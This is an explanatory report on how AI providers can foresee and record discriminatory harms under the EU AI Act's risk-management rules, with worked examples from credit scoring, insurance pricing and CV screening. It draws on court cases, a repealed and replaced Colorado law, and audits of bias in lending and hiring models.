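Averaging the ratings for different rights could hide a serious risk. Suppose a provider rates the warehouse tool's risk to equal treatment as very high, and its risks to privacy, data protection and free expression as low. On a scale from 1 for "low" to 4 for "very high", the average would be 1.75, below "medium". With separate ratings, the provider still has to deal with the risk to equal treatment.

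The note also explains why the data protection assessment that many companies already carry out is not enough. According to Rijo, companies in practice pay limited attention to other rights in these assessments. Mantelero told the Catalan data protection authority, APDCAT, that very few experts know how to assess fundamental rights, but that data protection officers are still the most suitable people to do it once they have the right training. A provider that follows this advice should probably pair its officer with someone who knows discrimination law.

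The note is advice for researchers who apply for EU funding, not official EU guidance. Rijo reports that its annex says AI can affect consumers' rights when lenders use it to score borrowers or insurers use it to set life and health premiums. If a provider borrows the method, its assessors may still disagree about whether a harm is medium or high. The provider also cannot use the ratings to resolve a conflict between rights. For example, it may need data on applicants' ethnic origin to detect discrimination, but collecting the data increases the risk to their privacy.

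### Choosing the measure after seeing the results

A provider can make almost any harm look smaller by choosing a convenient measure. The lender's model in the earlier example was calibrated, yet reliable borrowers in group B paid the higher price far more often than those in group A. If the provider measured both calibration and this gap but reported only calibration, it could mark the harm as absent.

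Researchers call this "metric shopping" or "fairness hacking". Gasiola and colleagues use "risk hacking" for the wider problem of companies choosing whichever interpretation of probability or severity suits them. Numbers can make the problem harder to notice, because a regulator with little technical training may hesitate to question a precise result. Ratings in words can be abused in a similar way. For example, a provider could call the number of people affected "low" by counting the applicants for one vacancy instead of everyone the tool will rank in a year.

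Article 9(8) offers some protection because it requires providers to test against metrics and thresholds they defined beforehand. A provider can strengthen this protection by choosing several metrics before it sees any results, including at least one that would reveal the harm it is most worried about. It should write down why it chose each metric and report all the results. If it changes a metric later, it should keep the original result in the file.

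### Colorado's shift from foreseeable to known risks

The US state of Colorado passed a law with a similar duty in 2024 but repealed it before it took effect. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) would have required developers to use reasonable care to protect people from "known or reasonably foreseeable risks" of algorithmic discrimination. Like the EU Act, it tied this duty to the system's intended use, covering only risks from "intended and contracted uses". If a developer met the law's other requirements, a court would have presumed that it had used reasonable care unless the state proved otherwise.

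Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block Colorado's AI Act, arguing that the term "algorithmic discrimination" was unconstitutionally vague, according to CFO Dive. The legislature replaced the law before its start date of 30 June 2026, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. The governor signed the replacement on 14 May. The new law removes the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026).

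The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers to tell deployers about a system's "known" limitations and risks. Developers no longer have a duty concerning reasonably foreseeable ones. This gives them a reason not to look for risks, since a company that never compares a system's results across groups will have few known risks to disclose.

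Developers still have some incentive to be careful because Colorado's discrimination laws continue to apply. A developer can also be liable if a deployer uses the system in a way the developer intended or advertised. But people usually bring such claims after the harm has happened, and only if they notice it.

Enforcement may be light at first. The attorney general published interim draft rules on 6 October 2026 and must adopt rules on disclosures and human review by 1 January. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), a submission for the US Chamber of Commerce, quotes a plan to focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations". The Chamber wants businesses to have at least twelve months after the rules are final before they must comply.

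For a provider that sells the same tool in Germany and Colorado, a search required by one law can trigger a duty to disclose under the other. If the provider finds through the search the EU Act requires that the tool undervalues people with employment gaps caused by illness, it now knows of the risk and will have to disclose it to employers in Colorado as well.

### Recording an excluded harm

A provider should be able to show later why it removed a harm from its list. "Not relevant, low probability" is a poor record, because it confuses foreseeability with likelihood and gives nobody a way to check the decision. Here is a fuller record for the warehouse tool, with invented details:

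| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Possible harm | Applicants from districts with many migrants rank lower because of their home address |
| Where the idea came from | A guide-word session with recruiters |
| Decision | Removed under the foreseeability test, Article 9(2)(a) |
| Reason | The software deletes addresses before it calculates scores, and the provider found no other way for an address to affect the ranking |
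| Evidence searched | Engineers reviewed the code and swapped the addresses on 2,000 test CVs, and no score changed. Staff also read incident reports about postcodes in other scoring systems and spoke to two migrant advice centres |
| What the decision does not cover | The names of schools and past employers can also reveal where someone lives. That harm stays in the catalogue as a separate entry |
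| Date, version and people responsible | 2 November 2026, version 1.4. The risk manager decided, and a colleague from outside the development team checked the decision |
| What would reopen it | A change to how the software reads CVs, a new input that contains location, a complaint about addresses, or a test that shows lower rankings for applicants from particular districts |

Discrimination by postcode is well known, so the provider had to investigate it. The provider ruled out this harm because the investigation found no way for this version of the tool to cause it, not because the harm was unlikely or expensive to fix.

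The provider kept the record narrow because writing "no discrimination by neighbourhood" would also have claimed that school names had no effect, which it had not tested. The date and version matter because people who know that a harm has happened tend to overestimate how predictable it was, and a dated record shows what the provider knew at the time.

The provider also needs someone to watch for events that would reopen the decision. It can add a check to its release process so that nobody can change how the software reads CVs without repeating the address test. It can also ask support staff to send the risk manager any complaint that mentions an address.

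## Credit scoring and insurance: foreseeing discriminatory prices

The supplier of the bank's credit model might describe its purpose as estimating the probability that a consumer who applies for a personal loan will default. This description does not mention prices. A provider that reads it literally will check whether the estimates are accurate, but may never ask whether some people will pay more than others who are just as likely to repay.

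To find that harm, the provider has to trace how the score affects the borrower. The model uses an applicant's details to estimate the probability of default, and the lender uses a rate table to convert that probability into the interest rate the borrower pays. The provider builds the model, but each lender writes its own rate table.

### Two equally risky borrowers

Jonas and Marta each apply for a €15,000 loan over five years. Suppose that both really have a 5.5% risk of defaulting. Jonas has never stopped working, and the model correctly predicts 5.5%. Marta spent two years at home with a child, and the model predicts 6.5%. An error of one percentage point looks minor, but its cost depends on the lender:

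| Lender's rate table | Jonas's rate | Marta's rate | Extra interest Marta pays over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone with a predicted risk below 10% pays 8% | 8% | 8% | €0 |
| The rate starts at 3.6% and rises by 0.8 points for each point of predicted risk | 8% | 8.8% | About €350 |
| People below 6% predicted risk pay 7%, and people from 6% to 10% pay 10% | 7% | 10% | About €1,300 |

The model and the scores are the same in every row. A provider that tests only the scores will record a small error for people with career breaks, and will not know whether that error costs those people nothing or €1,300.

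The provider therefore needs some rate tables. It can ask a few lenders for theirs, or reconstruct them from advertised rates if the lenders refuse. It should also try a harsh table with only two or three bands. It can run its test data through each table and compare the average price that women and men would pay at the same actual default rate. The purpose statement should say that lenders use the score to set interest rates, as the provider's sales staff probably tell them already.

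### The SCHUFA judgment

A provider might object that lenders set prices, so lenders are responsible for any unfair ones. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, made a similar argument before the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, a lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from the agency. When she asked SCHUFA what data it held about her, it gave her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

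EU data protection law restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. The court held that calculating a score is itself such a decision if the score plays a determining role in whether a bank grants credit. It relied on the German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse consumer loans in almost all cases. The German court also observed that the score normally determines "whether and how" a lender contracts with someone. The case was about a refusal, but "how" can naturally include the interest rate.

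The CJEU was concerned about a gap in legal protection. If only the lender's action counted as a decision, the applicant could not demand an explanation from the agency, and the lender would generally not have the information needed to explain the decision itself. A similar gap can arise with unfair prices, because the provider, which knows how the model treats career breaks, does not know what borrowers pay, and the lender does not know how the model works.

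The judgment interprets data protection law, not the AI Act, and applies only when lenders rely heavily on the score. It does not make a provider responsible for every rate table. But since December 2023, a provider would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen lenders basing their decisions on its scores.

### Pricing tools outside the Act

The European Commission's draft guidelines give the provider of a credit score even more reason to consider prices. They acknowledge that a score may directly influence a borrower's interest rate, but they would not classify an AI system that only sets loan prices as high-risk under the credit entry in Annex III, even if it uses a credit score. A system that assesses creditworthiness and sets the price in one integrated process would be high-risk.

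Suppose a lender buys a score from one company and a pricing tool from another. On the Commission's reading, only the score's provider must prepare a risk catalogue. If that catalogue covers only the accuracy of the score, the Act does not require any provider to examine the price. The lender might still find the problem through its own fundamental rights impact assessment, but it may not know why Marta's score is too high.

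The draft does not explain exactly how to tell a separate pricing tool from one that is half of an integrated process. A provider that sells both halves and designs them to work together should assume that the Act covers the combination.

Whether a credit-scoring model is high-risk also depends on the type of credit. The European Commission counts ordinary loans, mortgages and credit card limits as essential services, but not premium credit cards or special loans for travel and leisure. A model intended for both kinds is high-risk, and so is one that a bank uses both to score consumers and to calculate how much capital it must hold.

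### What earlier research on lending found

Researchers had documented many of the possible harms before the AI Act became law. Most of this work comes from the United States, where lenders must report data on mortgage applications, including applicants' race.

*Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2022) examines mortgages for which someone other than the lender bears most of the default risk. The government-backed companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac take on that risk for many loans and set a price for it. By comparing borrowers for whom that price was the same, the researchers could largely rule out credit risk as the reason for different interest rates. They estimated that Latino and Black borrowers paid over $450 million a year more than white borrowers with equivalent risk.

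An earlier version, *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2019), put the gap at 7.9 basis points for home-purchase mortgages and 3.6 for refinancing. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, so 7.9 basis points on a $300,000 mortgage come to about $240 in the first year. The gap was similar at FinTech lenders for loans backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, so automation had not removed it.

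Other economists dispute that these gaps show discrimination. American borrowers can often pay an upfront fee, called discount points, for a lower interest rate. Bhutta and Hizmo (2020), in *Do Minorities Pay More for Mortgages?*, also found differences in interest rates, but differences in discount points offset them. Lenders offered minority and white borrowers the same combinations of rates and points, and the groups tended to choose different ones. *Do Lenders Still Discriminate?* warns that this "menu problem" can cause some methods of detecting discrimination to give false results. A provider should therefore compare the total cost of a loan, including fees, as well as the interest rate.

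A provider should also check prices separately from approvals. *Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market* found that otherwise identical minority and white borrowers paid almost the same overall, but that automated underwriting was associated with smaller gaps in access to loans and slightly larger gaps in cost. A provider that measured only approvals could conclude that its system had made lending fairer and miss a small increase in what some groups pay.

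Upgrading a model can change prices even if the inputs stay the same. In *Predictably Unequal?* (2022), Andreas Fuster and colleagues used US mortgage data to compare traditional statistical models with machine learning. Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to benefit from the switch to machine learning. In the researchers' simulation of a credit market, machine learning increased the differences in interest rates both between and within groups. This was mainly because the newer models could fit more complicated patterns, not because they inferred borrowers' race from other information, so removing proxies would not have solved most of the problem.

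A different problem affects people with a "thin file", a credit history that contains few loans or covers only a few years. *How Costly is Noise?* (Blattner and Nelson, 2021) combined credit reports on 50 million American consumers with data on their homes, mortgages and backgrounds. By a standard measure of predictive accuracy, a widely used credit score was 7% to 9% worse at predicting default for minority or low-income mortgage applicants. Training a separate model for each group hardly helped. Differences in the credit reports, such as thin files and past defaults, explained about half the gap.

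Suppose half of the people with thin credit files have a 2% risk of default and the other half a 10% risk, but the model cannot tell them apart and gives them all a score of 6%. The score is calibrated, because 6% of the group do default, so a provider that checked only calibration would not notice that the lower-risk half pay for three times their actual risk.

Blattner and Nelson also simulated mortgage approvals with equally precise scores for every group, and the gap in approval rates fell by up to half. They did not model interest rates, so their study cannot show how much reliable borrowers with thin files overpay. It does show that better data is a more likely remedy than a more advanced model. A provider could, for example, let applicants add records of rent payments.

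### Language models as underwriters

Lenders do not normally use a language model alone to decide on loans, because conventional models usually predict default better from tabular data. But a language model can read bank statements or a letter explaining a missed payment, and a provider could use its assessment as an input to a conventional credit score. If an applicant's name or neighbourhood affects that assessment, it can also affect the price of the loan.

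In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (2024, updated 2025), Bowen, Stein and colleagues took 1,000 real mortgage applications and created six versions of each, changing only the applicant's race and credit score. GPT-4 Turbo recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white applicants, and suggested interest rates 35 basis points higher. The differences were larger for applicants with low credit scores. Eight models from three developers showed similar patterns, and disparities remained when only names or cities hinted at an applicant's race.

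The researchers then told GPT-4 Turbo to "use no bias". The gap in approvals disappeared, but a gap of 14 basis points in interest rates remained. A provider that tested only approvals would have concluded that the instruction had solved the problem.

Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, tested five open models on 197 simulated mortgage applications. When the prompt included the applicant's race along with detailed financial information, the models suggested rates that averaged 5 to 32 basis points higher for Black applicants. When the prompt instead named a historically Black university or one with almost no Black students, the gap was 1 to 16 basis points. They ran these tests in July 2024, on models that are now old.

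Tests of newer models have produced more reassuring results on name-based discrimination. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, and compared applications that differed only in the applicant's name. None of the 36 planned comparisons between racial groups showed a statistically significant difference after correction for the number of tests. However, the models were asked to rate, approve or rank applicants, not to set interest rates. The study also used only 12 basic loan applications and could not rule out small effects.

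In a preliminary paper, *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) also found no racial gap in mortgage approvals across 1,500 pairs of applications that differed only in the names. But their main model, Gemma 3, still carried information about the names' racial associations in its internal calculations. Strengthening that signal could reverse nearly all of the decisions in some tests. The researchers could also make the model consistently biased by retraining a tiny part of it. A provider that fine-tunes a language model on its own loan data should therefore repeat its fairness tests afterwards, even if the original model passed.

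Lending models may discriminate more by neighbourhood than by applicants' names. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) gave four small open models 8,373 real mortgage applications twice, changing only the neighbourhood details. Three of the models refused significantly more applications when the neighbourhood had many minority residents. In the worst case, one model refused 54.7% of applications when they came from Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, and 34.0% of the same applications when they came from white ones.

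The fourth model refused both versions about equally often, but listed more reasons for refusing applicants from minority neighbourhoods. It was also more likely to give the reason "other", which is hard for an applicant to challenge. Instructions to avoid bias sometimes reduced the gap in refusals and sometimes increased it. The prompts included the percentage of minority residents but not credit scores, so the models may have given the neighbourhood more weight than they would in practice.

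The bias can also favour minority applicants. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans about 6 percentage points more often for ethnic minority applicants, while its written reasoning mentioned ethnicity in under 2% of cases. A provider therefore cannot predict which group its model will favour, or rely on the model's explanations to find out. It has to test the exact version it sells, with the prompts and documents its customers will use, and it should test prices as well as approvals.

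### The Earnest settlement and US law

In July 2025, the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student loan company. According to the attorney general, the company's model used the average default rate at each applicant's college, which made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely to be refused or offered worse terms. The attorney general also alleged that Earnest had not tested its models for such effects, and that until 2023 it had automatically refused some applicants because of their immigration status. Because the company settled, no court ruled on the allegations.

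An applicant cannot change how former students of the same college repaid their loans. Their average repayment record may help to predict whether the applicant will default, but it can also reflect the former students' family wealth and how employers treated them. A European provider that uses a similar average for a college, an employer or a postcode now has a public example of the harm this could cause.

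The Massachusetts case relied partly on disparate impact, the American counterpart of indirect discrimination. Federal support for this principle has weakened. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing it. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed to stop recognising disparate impact claims under the rules that implement the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. A provider that sells its model in the United States should check which wording of the rules is in force when it releases the model.

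Removing disparate impact from those rules would not end all liability for it. In 2015 the Supreme Court accepted such claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, and states can enforce their own laws. The European duty to look for foreseeable harms does not depend on these changes.

### A short catalogue for the credit model

With this evidence, the provider could enter the following harms in its catalogue:

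| Possible harm and cause | People affected | Measure | What made it foreseeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model overestimates the risk of people with career breaks, and rate bands magnify the error | Mostly women, and other carers | Price difference between women and men with the same actual default rate, using several lenders' rate tables | The SCHUFA judgment shows how heavily lenders rely on scores, and the provider knows who tends to take career breaks |
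| The model cannot distinguish reliable from unreliable borrowers with thin files, so the reliable ones pay an average price | Young adults, recent migrants and people on low incomes | Predictive accuracy for each group, and the share of reliable borrowers in expensive bands | Blattner and Nelson's study of credit reports |
| A postcode or a college's default rate acts as a proxy for ethnic origin | Ethnic minorities from particular districts or colleges | Change in price when the provider changes only the postcode or college | The Earnest settlement, and a German law that bans credit scores based only on addresses |
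| A more complex model widens price differences after an upgrade | Groups whose predicted risk rises | Average price for each group before and after the upgrade | Fuster and colleagues' comparison of models |
| A language model that summarises applicants' documents reacts to names or neighbourhoods | Ethnic minorities, or another group, depending on the model | Approvals, prices and stated reasons for pairs of applications that differ in one detail | The experiments by Bowen and colleagues and Agarwal and colleagues |

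The provider can reduce most of these risks by changing the model. For rate tables, it depends on the lender, so it also needs to put a warning in the instructions for use. An effective warning gives the lender something to do:

> The score overestimates the risk of applicants with career breaks by about one percentage point on average. If you use a few wide rate bands, this can raise their interest rate by up to three percentage points. Before you introduce or change a rate table, compare the average price for women who repaid earlier loans with the average price for men who did. If the prices differ, use narrower bands or reduce the price difference between bands.

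A provider that knows the size and cause of the error should normally correct the model as well, rather than rely on the warning.

Some unfair prices do not belong in this catalogue. For example, a lender might charge more to customers who rarely compare offers. Changing the score would not help if it does not affect which customers pay more or how much they pay. But if the provider also sells a tool that predicts which customers are unlikely to leave, it should examine what lenders could do with the score and the tool together.

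### When a higher price for higher risk is justified

Lenders argue that riskier borrowers should pay more. If everyone paid the same rate, reliable borrowers would subsidise those who default, and lenders might refuse riskier applicants. These arguments are serious and may justify indirect discrimination under EU law.

Some American evidence also supports lenders. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* found that differences in observable risk explained most of the racial gap in mortgage refusals. A gap of one or two percentage points remained, at least partly because of risk factors that the researchers could not directly observe. When Bowen and colleagues accounted for credit risk, the racial gaps in real lenders' interest rates disappeared.

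But a lender still has to show that its own prices reflect risk. Marta's price does not, because she is no more likely to default than Jonas. Suppose instead that the model was right and her risk was 6.5%. If the lender loses €8,000 on an average default, one extra percentage point of risk costs it €80, but it charges her about €1,300.

The lender might reply that it has to set prices for whole bands. Suppose the average risk is 3% in the cheaper band and 8% in the more expensive one. The expected loss is then €400 higher in the expensive band, which leaves €900 of the surcharge unexplained. Some of that could be the cost of collecting debts or holding more capital. Unless the lender can show that such costs add up to €900, it will find it hard to argue that so large a surcharge is necessary. Narrower bands would also let it charge for risk without treating a one-point difference as if it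 were a five-point one.

The provider cannot do this calculation for every customer, but it can supply the default rate for each score range. A lender can then compare its prices with its expected losses before anyone complains.

### Life and health insurance

A provider of insurance software can hardly claim that it did not foresee the effect on prices, because setting prices is often the software's intended purpose. The European Commission's draft guidelines would treat a life or health insurance system as high-risk even if it only assesses risks or only sets prices. One example in the guidelines is a system that predicts a group's annual medical costs, then adds expenses and a profit margin to calculate the premium.

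The draft interprets life and health insurance broadly to include private long-term care insurance, personal pensions, and policies that repay a loan if the borrower dies. Insurers may use a credit score to assess the risk for these loan policies, so an inaccurate score could make Marta pay too much in both interest and insurance premiums on the same loan. If the provider markets the score for use with these policies, it should add the insurance premium to her entry.

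Sex is a special case because, in the EU, even accurate statistics do not justify using it to set premiums. EU law once let member states allow insurers to charge women and men different prices if reliable data showed that their risks differed. A Belgian consumer association, Test-Achats, challenged this exception, and in 2011 the EU's Court of Justice declared it invalid from 21 December 2012 (case C-236/09). The court held that letting the exception continue indefinitely was incompatible with the law's aim of equal treatment.

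Insurers can still use other factors that affect risk, even if those factors are more common among one sex. Under the Commission's guidance on the ruling, for example, a car insurer may charge more for cars with larger engines, although more men drive them, because engine size itself affects the risk.

The distinction is harder to apply to a life insurance model that uses applicants' occupations. Suppose nursery workers live longer than warehouse workers on average, and most nursery workers are women. The provider should compare the two occupations separately among women and among men. If nursery workers live longer in both comparisons, the occupation may be a real risk factor. If the difference disappears, the model is using the occupation as a proxy for sex, and the provider should remove it or find a more direct measure of risk.

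### Car insurance

Annex III does not cover car insurance, but researchers have found discriminatory prices there. In *Algorithmic Audit of Italian Car Insurance*, Alessandro Fabris and colleagues (2021) collected quotes for imaginary drivers from a popular comparison website. They changed one detail at a time to see how much it affected the price.

Sex and birthplace directly affected the quotes, despite rules against using them. Insurers often charged more to people born abroad or in certain Italian cities. In extreme cases, a driver born in Laos would have paid €1,000 more than an otherwise identical driver born in Milan. The researchers confirmed these direct effects with quotes from one insurer's own website. They also found that drivers with riskier profiles tended to see fewer offers, which makes it harder to find a cheap one.

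If a health insurance application form asks for place of birth, the same harm belongs in the risk catalogue of the AI system that sets the premiums. The provider could repeat the Italian test in an afternoon by changing the birthplace on a few hundred applications and comparing the premiums.

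## Employment screening: foreseeing unequal selection

The warehouse tool's provider had records of how long former employees stayed, so the tool predicts who will stay in the job for a year. The provider could have defined a good candidate differently, for example as someone recruiters hired in the past or someone managers rated highly. It can check some of the effects of this choice on different groups before it trains a model.

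### What "good candidate" means

Suppose an employer's records allow four definitions. The provider can calculate how many women and men count as good under each, as in this invented example:

| A good candidate is someone who | Women | Men | Women's rate ÷ men's rate | What else the label may record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| got the job after applying | 12% | 20% | 0.60 | Recruiters' preferences |
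| received a high performance rating | 45% | 40% | 1.13 | A stricter standard for hiring women in the first place |
| received a high rating for potential | 18% | 24% | 0.75 | Managers' guesses about who looks like a leader |
| stayed for a year | 60% | 70% | 0.86 | Pregnancy, caring duties, harassment and inflexible shifts |

A ratio far from 1 suggests which harm to test first, though it does not prove that a label is unfair. A label can still be unfair when the ratio is near or above 1, because only people who got the job have ratings. If recruiters accepted only exceptional women, those women may well outperform the average man.

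*"Potential" and the Gender Promotion Gap*, by Alan Benson, Danielle Li and Kelly Shue, found that among management-track employees at a large retail chain, women received higher performance ratings than men but lower ratings for potential. The women later outperformed men with the same potential ratings, so their managers had underestimated them. A model trained on the potential ratings would probably have repeated the mistake.

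Past hiring decisions can be discriminatory. In *Discrimination against Female Migrants Wearing Headscarves*, Doris Weichselbaumer (2016) sent German employers applications that were identical except for the applicant's name and photograph. "Sandra Bauer" received a positive response 18.8% of the time and "Meryem Öztürk" 13.5%. When Meryem wore a headscarf in the photograph, the figure fell to 4.2%. A provider that trains a model on decisions like these should expect it to penalise Turkish applicants whose CVs mention Turkish schools or languages, even if names and photographs are removed.

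### Amazon's recruiting tool

Jeffrey Dastin of Reuters described the best-known example in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018). From 2014, a team at Amazon built models that gave job applicants between one and five stars. The team trained them on CVs sent to the company over ten years, most of which came from men.

By 2015 Amazon had realised that the models did not treat women and men equally for software and other technical jobs. They marked down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. They also favoured verbs more common on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon's engineers made the models neutral to the terms they had found, but could not be sure there were no others. The company disbanded the team by early 2017. Reuters' sources said recruiters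 had looked at the recommendations without relying on them alone, while Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates.

In 2014 Amazon could have predicted that its hiring models would disadvantage women, even though nobody could reasonably have predicted the effect of the word "executed". It knew that most of its technical staff were men and that the models looked for patterns in past applications. There was also a precedent in a program that St George's Hospital Medical School in London used to choose applicants for interview, which Britain's Commission for Racial Equality reported on in 1988. The program reproduced the decisions of earlier selectors and gave lower scores to women and to people with non-European names.

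Amazon's team would have found part of the problem if it had added "women's" to the name of a club on a few hundred CVs and checked whether the star ratings changed.

### Language models that read CVs

Researchers have run this kind of test on language models, usually by changing the applicant's name. *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) tested three models that measure how closely a CV matches a job description. The tests used more than 500 CVs and 500 job descriptions from nine occupations. Names associated with white people did significantly better in about 85% of the tests, and women's names did significantly better than men's in only 11%. Black men were at a disadvantage in up to 100% of cases.

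These percentages are shares of statistical tests, one for each combination of model and occupation, so they do not show how many applicants would lose an interview. A small but consistent difference in scores could produce the same percentages. Wilson and Caliskan also found that document length and how common a name was affected selection, so a provider should test its system on CVs as long as the ones its customers receive.

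For *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (2025), Jiafu An and colleagues had five chat models score about 361,000 CVs. The models gave women higher scores than equally qualified men, but gave Black men lower scores. They estimated that these differences could change a candidate's probability of being hired by about 1 to 3 percentage points. A provider that tested only for sex might have concluded that the models favoured women and missed the lower scores for Black men.

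Newer models often show no gap between white and Black names, or one that favors Black names. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on whether to invite applicants to a telephone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of applicants who differed only in having a typically Black or typically white name. The oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo from 2023, accepted applicants with white names 2.12 percentage points more often. An earlier field experiment found a smaller gap, 1.6 points, among human recruiters at large American companies.

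None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, by between 0.37 and 3.01 points, although the two smallest gaps could be due to chance after correcting for the number of tests. The results for sex followed a similar pattern. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, and ten of the twelve later models tested favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4 mini, from March 2026, had no significant gap by race or sex.

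A model could treat thousands of applicants arbitrarily based on their names and still show a small average gap between groups, because the effects cancel out. Llama 3.1 8B favoured Black names by 3 points overall, but it gave the two applicants different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15% of the total. Gao and colleagues' figures imply that the Black applicant won about 2,180 of these pairs and the white applicant about 1,460. A provider should therefore report how many decisions change with the name as well as the average gap.

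The experiment was simpler than real hiring. The researchers gave the models the employer, job title and location but no full job description, used entry-level jobs in the United States, and switched off the newer OpenAI models' hidden reasoning. But Vohra and Ravikiran's tests also found no significant racial gaps in recent models.

Equal scores can also mean that a model is not assessing applicants properly. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) found that some models that appeared unbiased were only matching keywords. Others rated a CV differently once it had any name. One gave an underqualified applicant a lower score with a Black, Hispanic or white name than with none. Comparing only the three groups could have missed this, so it helps to test a nameless CV too.

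Given this evidence, a provider that uses a language model should write in its risk catalogue that the ranking may change with the applicant's name, in either direction, rather than just "the model disadvantages Black applicants." The provider should also list a preference for women as a risk, because men are also entitled to equal treatment. If the tool is intended for Germany, the test names should include Turkish, Arabic and Polish ones.

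### CVs written by the same model

Many applicants now use language models to write their CVs, and employers use similar models to judge them. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) tested whether a model prefers its own writing. The researchers took 2,245 CVs people had written before such models were common, and asked several models to write a new opening summary for each. Each model then compared its own summary with the original and chose the better one.

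The researchers measured bias as the difference between how often the model chose its own summary and how often it chose the person's. After adjusting for writing quality, they found a bias of 67% to 82% in the larger models. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B tended to choose their own summaries even when human judges preferred the original. Preferences between different models were less consistent, and GPT-4o tended to choose DeepSeek-V3's summaries over its own.

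Xu and colleagues also simulated shortlists for 24 occupations. In each round, a model chose four finalists from ten CVs, five with summaries written by people and five with summaries it had written itself. Applicants with the model's summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than those with human-written ones. At the top of that range, they would take about 2.5 of the four places on average, compared with two if the model had no preference.

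The effect may be smaller in real screening tools, because in the main experiment the model received only the summaries and had to choose one. Telling models to ignore who wrote the text, or combining their votes with those of smaller models, reduced the bias by 17% to 63%.

A provider that built a CV-ranking tool on a language model in early 2023 had a reasonable excuse for not listing the risk that the tool would favour CVs written by the same model. Later that year, researchers reported that models used as judges could favour their own answers, and in 2024 others linked this to the models' ability to recognise their own text. From 2024, a provider could have foreseen the harm by combining this research with the fact that applicants were already using chatbots to write CVs. Since September 2025, it could have read about the harm directly in the study by Xu and colleagues.

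Writing a CV without help is not a protected characteristic, so the provider also has to consider which groups of applicants do it. If older applicants use chatbots less, a model that ranks chatbot-written CVs higher will put them at a disadvantage. It may help migrants who use a chatbot to correct their German. The provider can test the effect by having the model polish some real CVs and checking how far they rise in the ranking.

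### Age, disability and career gaps

Fewer experiments on language models cover age, disability or career gaps, so a provider should also look at how employers have treated applicants in these groups. Those employers' decisions may be in the system's training data.

- **Age.** David Neumark, Ian Burn and Patrick Button (2019) sent more than 40,000 applications for *Is It Harder for Older Workers to Find Jobs?* Women close to retirement age received 47% fewer responses for administrative jobs than young women did.
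- **Disability.** In *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (2024), Kate Glazko and colleagues added a disability-related award, scholarship and other achievements to a CV. GPT-4 should have preferred the stronger CV, but ranked it first in only about a quarter of 60 trials.
- **Career gaps.** Katherine Weisshaar (2018), in *From Opt Out to Blocked Out*, compared fictional mothers applying for professional jobs in the United States. Employers responded to 15.3% of those in work, 9.7% of those who had lost their jobs and 4.9% of those who had stayed at home with their children.

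Weisshaar's result suggests that the reason for an employment gap matters as well as its length. A provider that only compares applicants with and without gaps could miss that its tool treats parents worse than people who lost their jobs.

### Mobley v. Workday

Career gaps are also at issue in a major American lawsuit about hiring software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used its AI tools and was rejected every time, according to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). Some of the plaintiffs' rejections allegedly came within hours. The plaintiffs say Mobley's CV could have revealed his race because it lists Morehouse, a historically Black college.

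The court has allowed discrimination claims against Workday, the supplier, to continue, although Workday argues that its customers make the decisions. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that the judge, Rita Lin, did not accept that Workday was an employment agency, but found it plausible that employers had delegated to it some of their traditional work of rejecting and advancing candidates. That could make Workday their "agent". She dismissed the claim that Workday intended to discriminate, so the case is mainly about unequal effects.

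In May 2025 the judge provisionally let people aged 40 or over join an age discrimination claim together. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes the legal bar for this as low. On 22 June 2026 she also let claims under California law proceed, along with a claim that the software can reject people because of "proxy indicators" of disability or illness, such as gaps in employment. Workday calls the claims false and says its technology looks only at job qualifications, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026).

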